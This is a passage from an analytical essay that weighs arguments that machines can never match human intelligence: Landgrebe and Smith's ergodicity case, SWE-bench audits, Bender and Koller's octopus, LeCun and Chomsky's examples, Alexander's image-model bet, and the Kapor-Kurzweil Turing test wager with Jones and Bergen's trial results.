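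Children are a more awkward case for the argument from the Ingenia Theorem. A child learns to behave like the people around it in a few years, from a feasible number of examples. It starts with an evolved brain that is already good at this kind of learning. Computer scientists call such a head start an inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find a useful one.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

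The Ingenia argument assumes one fixed distribution of human behaviour. Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, deny that one exists, so their objection applies before any data is collected. They set out their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in their October 2026 essay.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument rests on the limits of modelling rather than on Penrose's claim that the mind uses uncomputable physics. A computer runs algorithms, and they hold that algorithms implement mathematical models. They conclude that if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no computer can reproduce what the system does. They think nobody can obtain such a model of what they call complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts,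 and have no stable set of possible states. A human being in a natural and social environment is one example.

The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each. A process is *non-ergodic* if the two averages differ, or if the average over a single run never settles down. For example, if many people each pick a two-headed or two-tailed coin at random and keep tossing it, about half of all the tosses will be heads, but each person will see only heads or only tails.

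Landgrebe and Smith take a more interesting example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount. In the long run, wins and losses are about equally common, so the typical multiplier per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

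If four players start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four equally likely results of two rounds, they end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52p. A very small number of players with enormous winnings account for the difference.

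So the average across a population can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one member of it. But anyone who watches a few hundred rounds of the gamble can learn the two multipliers and how often each occurs, and then calculate all of the figures above. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. So non-ergodicity alone isn't enough for their conclusion, which depends mostly on the claim that complex systems lack such patterns.

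### From changing data to "never"

A training method adjusts a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples:

> (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for the input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures how bad the difference between the two outputs is. Engineers use this figure, or the same figure for separate test examples, to estimate how well the model will do in use. The standard guarantees for this estimate assume that the examples and the cases met in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes break this assumption, so excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future. They say that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, and conclude that nobody can ever take an adequate sample of human behaviour and that no machine will ever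 have general intelligence.

They are right that the guarantee disappears when the distribution changes. A spam filter trained ten years ago, for example, would miss a lot of today's spam. But a changing distribution is not the same as non-ergodicity. The coin-tossers' process is non-ergodic, although nothing about it changes over time. A model trained only on July's weather will fail in January, even though the seasons repeat and a few years of records would fix the problem.

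A model can handle new cases correctly even when nothing guarantees that it will, because new cases often follow old rules. For example, small networks that have learned a general method for modular addition correctly answer sums that were not in their training data. A language model's training data also doesn't have to contain everything the model will need, because the model can read about new events in its prompt and look things up if its harness allows it.

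Landgrebe and Smith can get from "no guarantee" to "never" only if too little carries over from one situation to the next. This is false for much of human life, since grammar, arithmetic and the way objects fall stay much the same from year to year. They grant that partial models of complex systems exist, and that language models have captured mostly correct syntax. But they argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs and brain diseases that disturb only part of it can badly disrupt thought. This is evidence that a human brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system would need the same ones.

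### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith sometimes appeal to a 1989 theorem, which George Cybenko proved in one form and Kurt Hornik and two colleagues in another. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy if it has enough units and the inputs stay within fixed bounds. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

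Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also say that real environments have no fixed bounds, and that the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate, which they deny exists. The point about training is correct and is enough to block the argument. The point about stability is less convincing, because although people's behaviour changes with their circumstances, the function could take those circumstances and the person's history as input.

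A deeper objection comes from a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer, because an ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain, and the simulation would presumably behave as intelligently as the original.

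Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and they don't think that modern physics supports it.
- Simulating a brain would require its exact equations and its starting state. That means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with surroundings that constantly affect them, and nobody can measure all this.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain. It would not predict what an open environment will do next.

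The second reply is the best of them. It is a good argument against trying to get AGI by copying a brain atom by atom, but almost nobody is trying to do that, and it seems unlikely that every particle matters. In the comments on a 2023 review of the book at Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI, one reader wrote that nobody has a complete model of even a single neuron. Another argued that simulating neurons precisely enough to reproduce their function would not require simulating atoms. Both may be right, since a model can leave out a lot and still work. For example, programmers built chess programs that beat grandmasters without having a model of a grandmaster's brain.

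The third reply sets a standard that people don't meet, because a person can't predict what will happen next in an open environment either. If a simulated person could respond to new events about as well as a real one, most people would say that the machine had general intelligence, even though it couldn't forecast the future.

### How brains manage

Landgrebe and Smith hold that people can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. This claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. A brain has only the past to work with, through its own experience and what its ancestors' survival built into its genes. Brains would fail too if nothing useful carried over from the past to new situations, and a trained machine might also be able to use whatever does carry over.

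A commenter at Astral Codex Ten asked whether the argument "proves too much", because anything that is mathematically impossible for a computer should be impossible for a person too. One reply would be that brains do something no computer can do, and another commenter answered that a materialist needn't believe that a Turing machine can compute the laws of physics. The second commenter is right, but Landgrebe and Smith can't make much use of this reply, because they say explicitly that they don't claim the behaviour of a complex system is uncomputable once its equations are known.

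Landgrebe and Smith could say instead that brains have data which machines can never get. In the second edition of their book, they state that nobody could ever provide training data for practical intelligence, the unconscious skill people use to walk through a crowd or handle a tool. This is plausible for a system trained only on text, but less plausible for a robot that can record its own movements and what happens after each one. Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a child's body can gather the relevant experience and a robot's can't.

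Evolution may still have produced something too complicated for engineers to understand or to reproduce by training. But that is a claim about how hard the job is, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not show that the job is impossible.

Other scholars have been more sympathetic. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, calls it important and far-reaching. More than eighteen authors contributed papers and reviews, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*. At least one contributor endorsed the argument, while another thought it left room for hybrid systems that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith (2024) discussed the contributions in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* and explained where they disagreed.

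In that reply they adopt a definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. An organism behaves intelligently when it responds suitably, suddenly and without trial and error to a situation that is new to both it and its species. This definition excludes a chemist who finds a new drug after testing 500 compounds, and most mathematicians on Feferman's account of how they work. It also makes the thesis easier to defend, because its defenders can say that a machine that solved a new problem after several attempts did not show intelligence.

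### The SWE-bench audits

Much of Landgrebe and Smith's essay is about whether tests of AI systems can be trusted, because many people think the results have already refuted their argument. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A system has to fix a reported fault, and the project's own tests are used to check the repair. The best systems were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

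In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and Landgrebe and Smith report that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which is strong evidence of contamination. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

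Contamination makes the scores too high, whereas a test that rejects correct solutions makes them too low. If 59.4% of the 138 problems were flawed, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If all of those flaws made an honest pass impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and systems near 80% would have had little room left to improve. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show whether the systems' true ability was higher or lower.

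Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, whose designers included held-out commercial code to limit contamination. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith fairly point out that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination doesn't explain the whole gap. But they give no scores from after the release. A low first score is to be expected on a hard new test whether the weakness is permanent or not, and only the scores of later models can show which it is. METR's time horizons, which come from a different set of tasks, rose steeply over the same period.

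Landgrebe and Smith make similar complaints about other tests. When researchers hid a wrong answer option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith see these as examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also blame AI-written code for high maintenance costs and failures such as Amazon's outages of March 2026, though they concede in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output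 carefully.

### What Landgrebe and Smith would have to accept

Landgrebe and Smith admit that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A faulty benchmark shows only that one test failed to measure what some machines could do. They also acknowledge that models still achieve measurable but more modest results on tests designed to resist contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if evaluators use non-ergodic data, withhold the data during training, keep renewing them and prevent developers from optimising for the test. Their reason is that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, that claim is already false, because almost any prompt of a few hundred words is a sequence that no model has seen before, and models regularly handle such prompts. Landgrebe and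 Smith presumably mean situations of a new kind, and they cite Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* as early support. Tests on unseen interactive environments, such as ARC-AGI, come closer to what they describe.

But they set no pass mark or deadline, and they don't say that a machine's success would change their minds. They could reply that the test environment wasn't truly complex, or that the machine had relied on trial and error. To make the prediction testable, they would have to agree with an opponent beforehand on which environments qualify and how well people do in them. If machines then matched people year after year while the evaluators kept changing the tasks, it would be very hard to keep believing that trained systems can't handle new situations.

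## Named examples said to be beyond language and image models

Landgrebe and Smith never name a task that would count against their argument if a machine did it. Other critics have given examples, sometimes including the exact prompt. Such examples are easy to check, but it isn't always clear how much of a critic's argument depends on them.

### The octopus and the sum

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

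The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to messages with similar wording. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and Bender and Koller think A would then discover the deception if she survived.

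They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The octopus has seen many expressions but never an intent. They argue that a language model, by which they mean any system trained only to predict strings, is in the same position, and conclude that this training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

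They make the same point about the programming language Java. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, cannot work out what a program will output. They concede that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input, but reply that a learner could use the tests only if its designer had equipped it to recognise them. That seems wrong. If the next piece of text in a test is the correct output, then computing the output is a good way to predict the text, and ordinary training rewards it.

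In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five of its continuations. Four began with the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a conversation. Bender and Koller judged the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

This prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 came out in May 2020, a few weeks before the conference where Bender and Koller presented theirs. With some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers found fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions in the training data, so memorised sums can't explain the score. In 2022 Scott Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 some word problems that GPT-2 had failed. He reports in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten,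 that it correctly counted three trophies on a table and four cookies on plates.

The original GPT-3 is better evidence here than any current product because OpenAI trained it only to predict text, which made it a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Companies now also train their models on images and with rewards, and Bender and Koller never denied that a system with such extra information could learn some meaning. A current model may be able to count the dogs in a photograph, another of their examples, but it was trained on pictures paired with words, and their argument is about models that weren't.

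Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-2 may have been too small, or that a model can learn something like a world model from text alone. Either way, arithmetic was probably a poor example, because the text of correct sums shows the rules for adding numbers, while the word "coconut" doesn't show what a coconut looks like.

The failed prediction does not weaken the thesis about meaning, because that thesis is a category claim. If meaning is a link to something outside language, no output can show that a model trained only on language has it.

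But Bender and Koller also made claims about behaviour. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A system could instead learn a rule, as GPT-3 seems to have done for short sums. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller allowed that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if these became as accurate as systems that had such examples, but added that this might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given that reply, it is hard to see what result would have changed their minds about meaning.

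The sum was never central to their case, and its failure as an example doesn't appear to have changed Bender's mind. Slides from a 2023 course at the University of Washington still present the 2020 argument, and *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, is at least as critical of language models.

### A pushed table and a stubborn man

LeCun gave his best-known example in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said he believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

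A model got LeCun's example right about a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasons about such situations easily. A model can even improve on LeCun's answer by adding that the object moves with the table only if the table's acceleration stays below μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between them and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.4, the object slips when the table accelerates faster than about 4 metres per second squared.

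GPT-4 isn't a clean test of a claim about text, because OpenAI also trained it on images and then refined it with human feedback. The interview had also put the example into text that later models could train on. Still, LeCun's reasoning had a gap from the start, because a model can infer a rule that no book states from its consequences, and plenty of stories mention cups on trays and suitcases on trains.

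LeCun used the table example to illustrate his general claim that language models lack a world model, and he kept that claim when models began to answer correctly. If Guerzhoy is right that the claim is about learnability, each physical question that a text-only model gets right weakens it a little, but no single question settles it.

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull gave a grammatical example in their 2023 essay, the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that it means "John is so stubborn that he will not talk to someone or other". That reading would be right if the sentence ended "to talk to Bill", so a program that matched surface patterns might well confuse the two.

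After the essay appeared, readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and reported that it gave the right reading. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT grasps syntax, since Chomsky has used the sentence since the 1980s and linguistics textbooks explain it. A better test would use many new pairs, such as "Mary is too angry to argue with" and "Mary is too angry to argue with Tom". The words "may well" also make the prediction hard to refute. Chomsky and his co-authors didn't treat the sentence as decisive. They thought the programs' "deepest flaw" was an inability to tell what is possible from what isn't, including in language.

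### Impossible languages

Chomsky holds that children learn to speak quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can acquire. An impossible language breaks these restrictions, for example by placing a word based on how many words come before it. According to the 2023 essay, programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". This claim about machine limits is unusual because the supposed defect is the absence of a limit that people have.

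Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering English and training models on the results. Their text came from BabyLM, a collection meant to be closer in size to what a child encounters than the usual training data. They trained a fresh copy of the small version of GPT-2 on each language, five times over with different random starting points. These were some of the languages:

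| Language | How it changes an English sentence |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Puts the tokens in a new random order every time |
| Fixed shuffle | Scrambles all sentences of the same length in the same way |
| Local shuffle | Rearranges tokens in a fixed way within blocks of 3, 5 or 10 |
| Even-odd shuffle | Puts the tokens in even positions first, then those in odd positions |
| Partial reversal | Inserts a marker at a random point and reverses everything after it |
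| Word hop | Puts the sign for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb |

Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Random shuffles gave the highest perplexity, followed by fixed shuffles. In a second experiment, models trained on the word-hop language assigned a higher probability to a misplaced verb sign than models trained on a version with the sign directly after the verb. The researchers concluded that their results strongly challenge the claims of Chomsky and others.

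Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 2020 experiment was the only one Chomsky and his co-authors had cited. They point out that a random shuffle contains no word order to learn, so it is no surprise that models do badly on it. A fixed shuffle does contain a rule, but the rule sets a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, and any theory would predict that many orders are harder to learn than one. The models learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including partial reversal, which Bowers and Mitchell had devised.

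The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A single language that models learn much less easily than English is enough to refute the claim that they learn everything equally well, while a single impossible language that they learn easily is enough to refute the claim that they share the human restrictions. These refutations are compatible, and on this evidence both are probably right. Chomsky's claim was too strong as he stated it, but the evidence so far has not refuted the weaker claim that models can learn some languages no child could.

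Later studies fit this mixed picture, at least as Bowers and Mitchell describe them:

- Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several natural languages and again found that models learned some impossible variants easily and struggled with shuffled ones.
- Ziv and colleagues (2025) found that models had no trouble with several impossible languages, including partially reversed ones.
- Xu and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are merely implausible. Models struggled with some of them, but the researchers warn that errors in constructing the texts may account for this.
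- Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards, and they did as well as models trained on the normal version.

Tim Hunter raised a different problem in a 2025 article. According to its title, Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites the article. Chomsky's theory contrasts rules about constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, with rules about positions in a row of words. Placing a sign directly after the verb follows a rule about position, just as placing it four words later does. So the word-hop experiment may show only that models learn short-distance rules more easily.

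It is also uncertain which languages humans cannot learn. Kallini and colleagues note that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and no one will test the question by raising a child on partially reversed English. Their models were also small and of an old design. A larger model might learn word hop at least as easily as English, which would support Chomsky's case.

### Alexander's wager on image models

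In 2022 image models were bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description as specified. When Alexander asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the right sorts of shapes and colours in the wrong arrangements. He expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor disagreed. He thought the problems came from the lack of "an actual internal world model", and that really solving them would take human-level AI.

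They bet $100 on five prompts:

1. A woman in a library, in stained glass. A raven on her shoulder holds a key in its beak.
2. A man in a factory, painted in oils, "looking at a cat wearing a top hat".
3. Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. A 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox.
5. Pixel art of a farmer who is in a cathedral and holding a red basketball.

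On 1 June 2025 the bettors would use the best model available to generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images was right "in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disagreements. The bettors allowed robots in place of people because some models refused to draw people.

Three months later Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Many readers objected. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI outputs, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine approved the best cat picture, but they split five to five on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought that the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The scores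 over the three years were:

| Date | Model | Graded by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's approval | 5 |

The January 2024 verdict surprised forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would pass by the end of 2023. Graders kept disagreeing, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 four passes. The final result was much clearer, with GPT-4o getting all five prompts right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.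 Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

### What the terms settled

The written terms set a date, a pass mark and a judge clearly enough that even critics of Alexander's conclusions agree he won. They were less clear about what counted as a correct picture. Some of Surge AI's raters noticed that the second prompt leaves unclear whether the man or the cat is wearing the hat.

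The pass mark was also more lenient than "in every particular" suggests. Suppose a model draws each prompt correctly only one time in ten. The chance of at least one good picture in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which makes the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five about 77%. Such a model would probably have won the bet for Alexander. GPT-4o did far better than the terms required, so this didn't matter, but a narrow win would have been poor evidence of reliability.

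The terms also did not cover everything Alexander and Vitor disagreed about. Alexander had expected the problems to last months, but they lasted between two and three years. He had also guessed that a DALL-E 3 that was bigger "but otherwise basically no different" would solve them. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts, and GPT-4o generates images by a different method. The result is therefore good evidence that the problem could be solved by 2025, but much weaker evidence that size alone solved it. Vitor could say that GPT-4o has the world model he thought necessary, or that these prompts never needed one. Either way, he was wrong to think they needed human-level AI.

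The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepted the result in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander also reported a failure, on a prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key.

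Contamination can't explain all of the improvement. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten changed two older examples, asking for a different arrangement of coloured blocks and for a horse riding a cowboy, and ChatGPT drew both correctly. It made many errors when asked to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. The commenter blamed some of these errors on drawing, not comprehension. Image models nearly always draw watches at ten past ten, but when the commenter asked for a diagram in code, ChatGPT at least tried to show 3:20.

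Image models have kept improving since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as one of his examples in 2022. The picture is a single informal result, and the astronaut's toes are strange, but the riders are in the right order.

Marcus predicts that, because of "limitations inherent in LLMs", people will still easily find failures of compositionality at the end of 2027. He sets a deadline but doesn't define what counts as finding them easily. He found half a dozen failures in under an hour and said they would be evident to a teenager, which suggests a test in which several teenagers each spend an hour with the best image model available at the deadline, and a judge whom both sides accept counts the failures they find.

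## The Turing test and the Kapor-Kurzweil wager

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of conversation, by 2029. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicts that none will. Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technological forecasts, predicts that one will. Their bet is larger and longer than Alexander and Vitor's $100 bet on pictures, which had a result after three years. Kapor and Kurzweil had to write most of the rules themselves, because Alan Turing had not specified them.

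### The imitation game

Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which also answers the objection from Gödel's theorem. He thought "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's written questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's place.

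Read literally, this makes the man's success rate the pass mark. If men fooled the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine would need to do so in 30% too. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part. This leads to the version most people know, where the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and must decide which is the person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

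*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate particular individuals, points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion. People often treat them as the rules for passing. In 2014, for example, the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because it fooled a third of the judges.

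Turing said little about who should judge. The forecast mentions an "average" interrogator, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said the judge "should not be expert about machines". He specified how long the questioning should last only in the forecast, and he gave no rule for choosing the human opponent. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that Turing kept varying the conditions because he meant the game as a thought experiment.

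Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A machine could easily pass with a stranger enjoying a chat but fail with an expert looking for faults.

### The terms of the wager

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, fill two of the seats and choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human opponents, called foils, whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three foils for two hours by text message, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials.

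The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. The $20,000 will then go to the Kurzweil Foundation, according to *Bet 1*, the wager's entry on the website Long Bets (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). If no computer passes, the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor helped to found.

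Most of these rules settle details that Turing left open. Two hours gives a judge time to return to an earlier subject and notice a contradiction, which is hard to do in five minutes. The wager uses three human foils because a machine facing only one might win if that person wrote stiffly. The judges don't know the foils, so they can't recognise a friend by a shared memory. All the candidates may invent a life story, so the computer doesn't fail just because it never had a childhood. The rules also bar foils whose intelligence has been "enhanced" by a machine. Today a foil with a phone could break this rule by pasting in a chatbot's answers, though the idea may have seemed fanciful in 2002.

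The rules leave the judges' expertise to the committee. They also don't specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass, which matters because even a very good imitator could fail a trial. Suppose the computer imitates humans so well that the judges rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls the lowest-ranked one a machine. Without ties, two of the four candidates would meet the ranking condition in each trial. Ties raise the average number who meet it to 2.25, so the computer's chance of meeting it is 2.25/4, or about 56%. On these assumptions, whenever the computer meets the ranking condition it also meets the other one, so this is also its chance of passing a trial.

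A perfect imitator would therefore have about an 18% chance of passing all three trials, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. Before anyone sees a transcript, the committee should decide how many trials the imitator must pass. Kurzweil may also request extra sessions if he raises the money for them, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two before the final one in 2029.

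Kapor bet against the machine because he thought people learn mainly from experience, through a body, emotions and a life among other people, and that what they learn from books builds on this. A judge can ask about any part of human life, so he expected a machine that had only read about it to give itself away.

Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he also thought that engineers would reverse-engineer the human brain and write programs that think as it does. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines, he posted a transcript to show how poor its answers were and didn't claim victory. He expects many more dubious claims that a machine has passed before one really does.

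Companies built the systems that now imitate people best by training them mostly on text, not by reverse-engineering the brain as Kurzweil expected. Kapor thought learning from text was inadequate. If one of these systems wins the bet for Kurzweil, he will have been wrong about the method, but the result will count more directly against Kapor's argument than a copied brain would have.

### Jones and Bergen's trial

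In March 2025 two cognitive scientists reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) that language models had passed, in five-minute games, a version of the test with a judge, a person and a machine. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator had two chat windows open, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, in which the median conversation had eight messages.

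They gave the models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak imitator. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person:

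| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the 70% in Turing's forecast with interrogators' accuracy against GPT-4.5 with the persona, which was only 27%, when guessing would give 50%. But Turing's figure is a very lenient standard. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within seven percentage points of meeting it, as interrogators were right 77% of the time.

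Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a real person may not fit it. Unlike the machine, the human witnesses had no instructions to play a shy 19-year-old, and they might have done better with them. A score of 73% also means that the machine was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who learned to pick the less convincing witness would have been right 73% of the time, but the players never found out whether their verdicts were correct.

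GPT-4.5 scored only 36% without the persona, so one could credit the researchers who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that slang alone can't explain how a machine beats real people in direct comparisons. Their reply seems right if the claim is about what a model can do with a suitable prompt. But the basic prompt told the models the goal, and they couldn't work out how to achieve it themselves.

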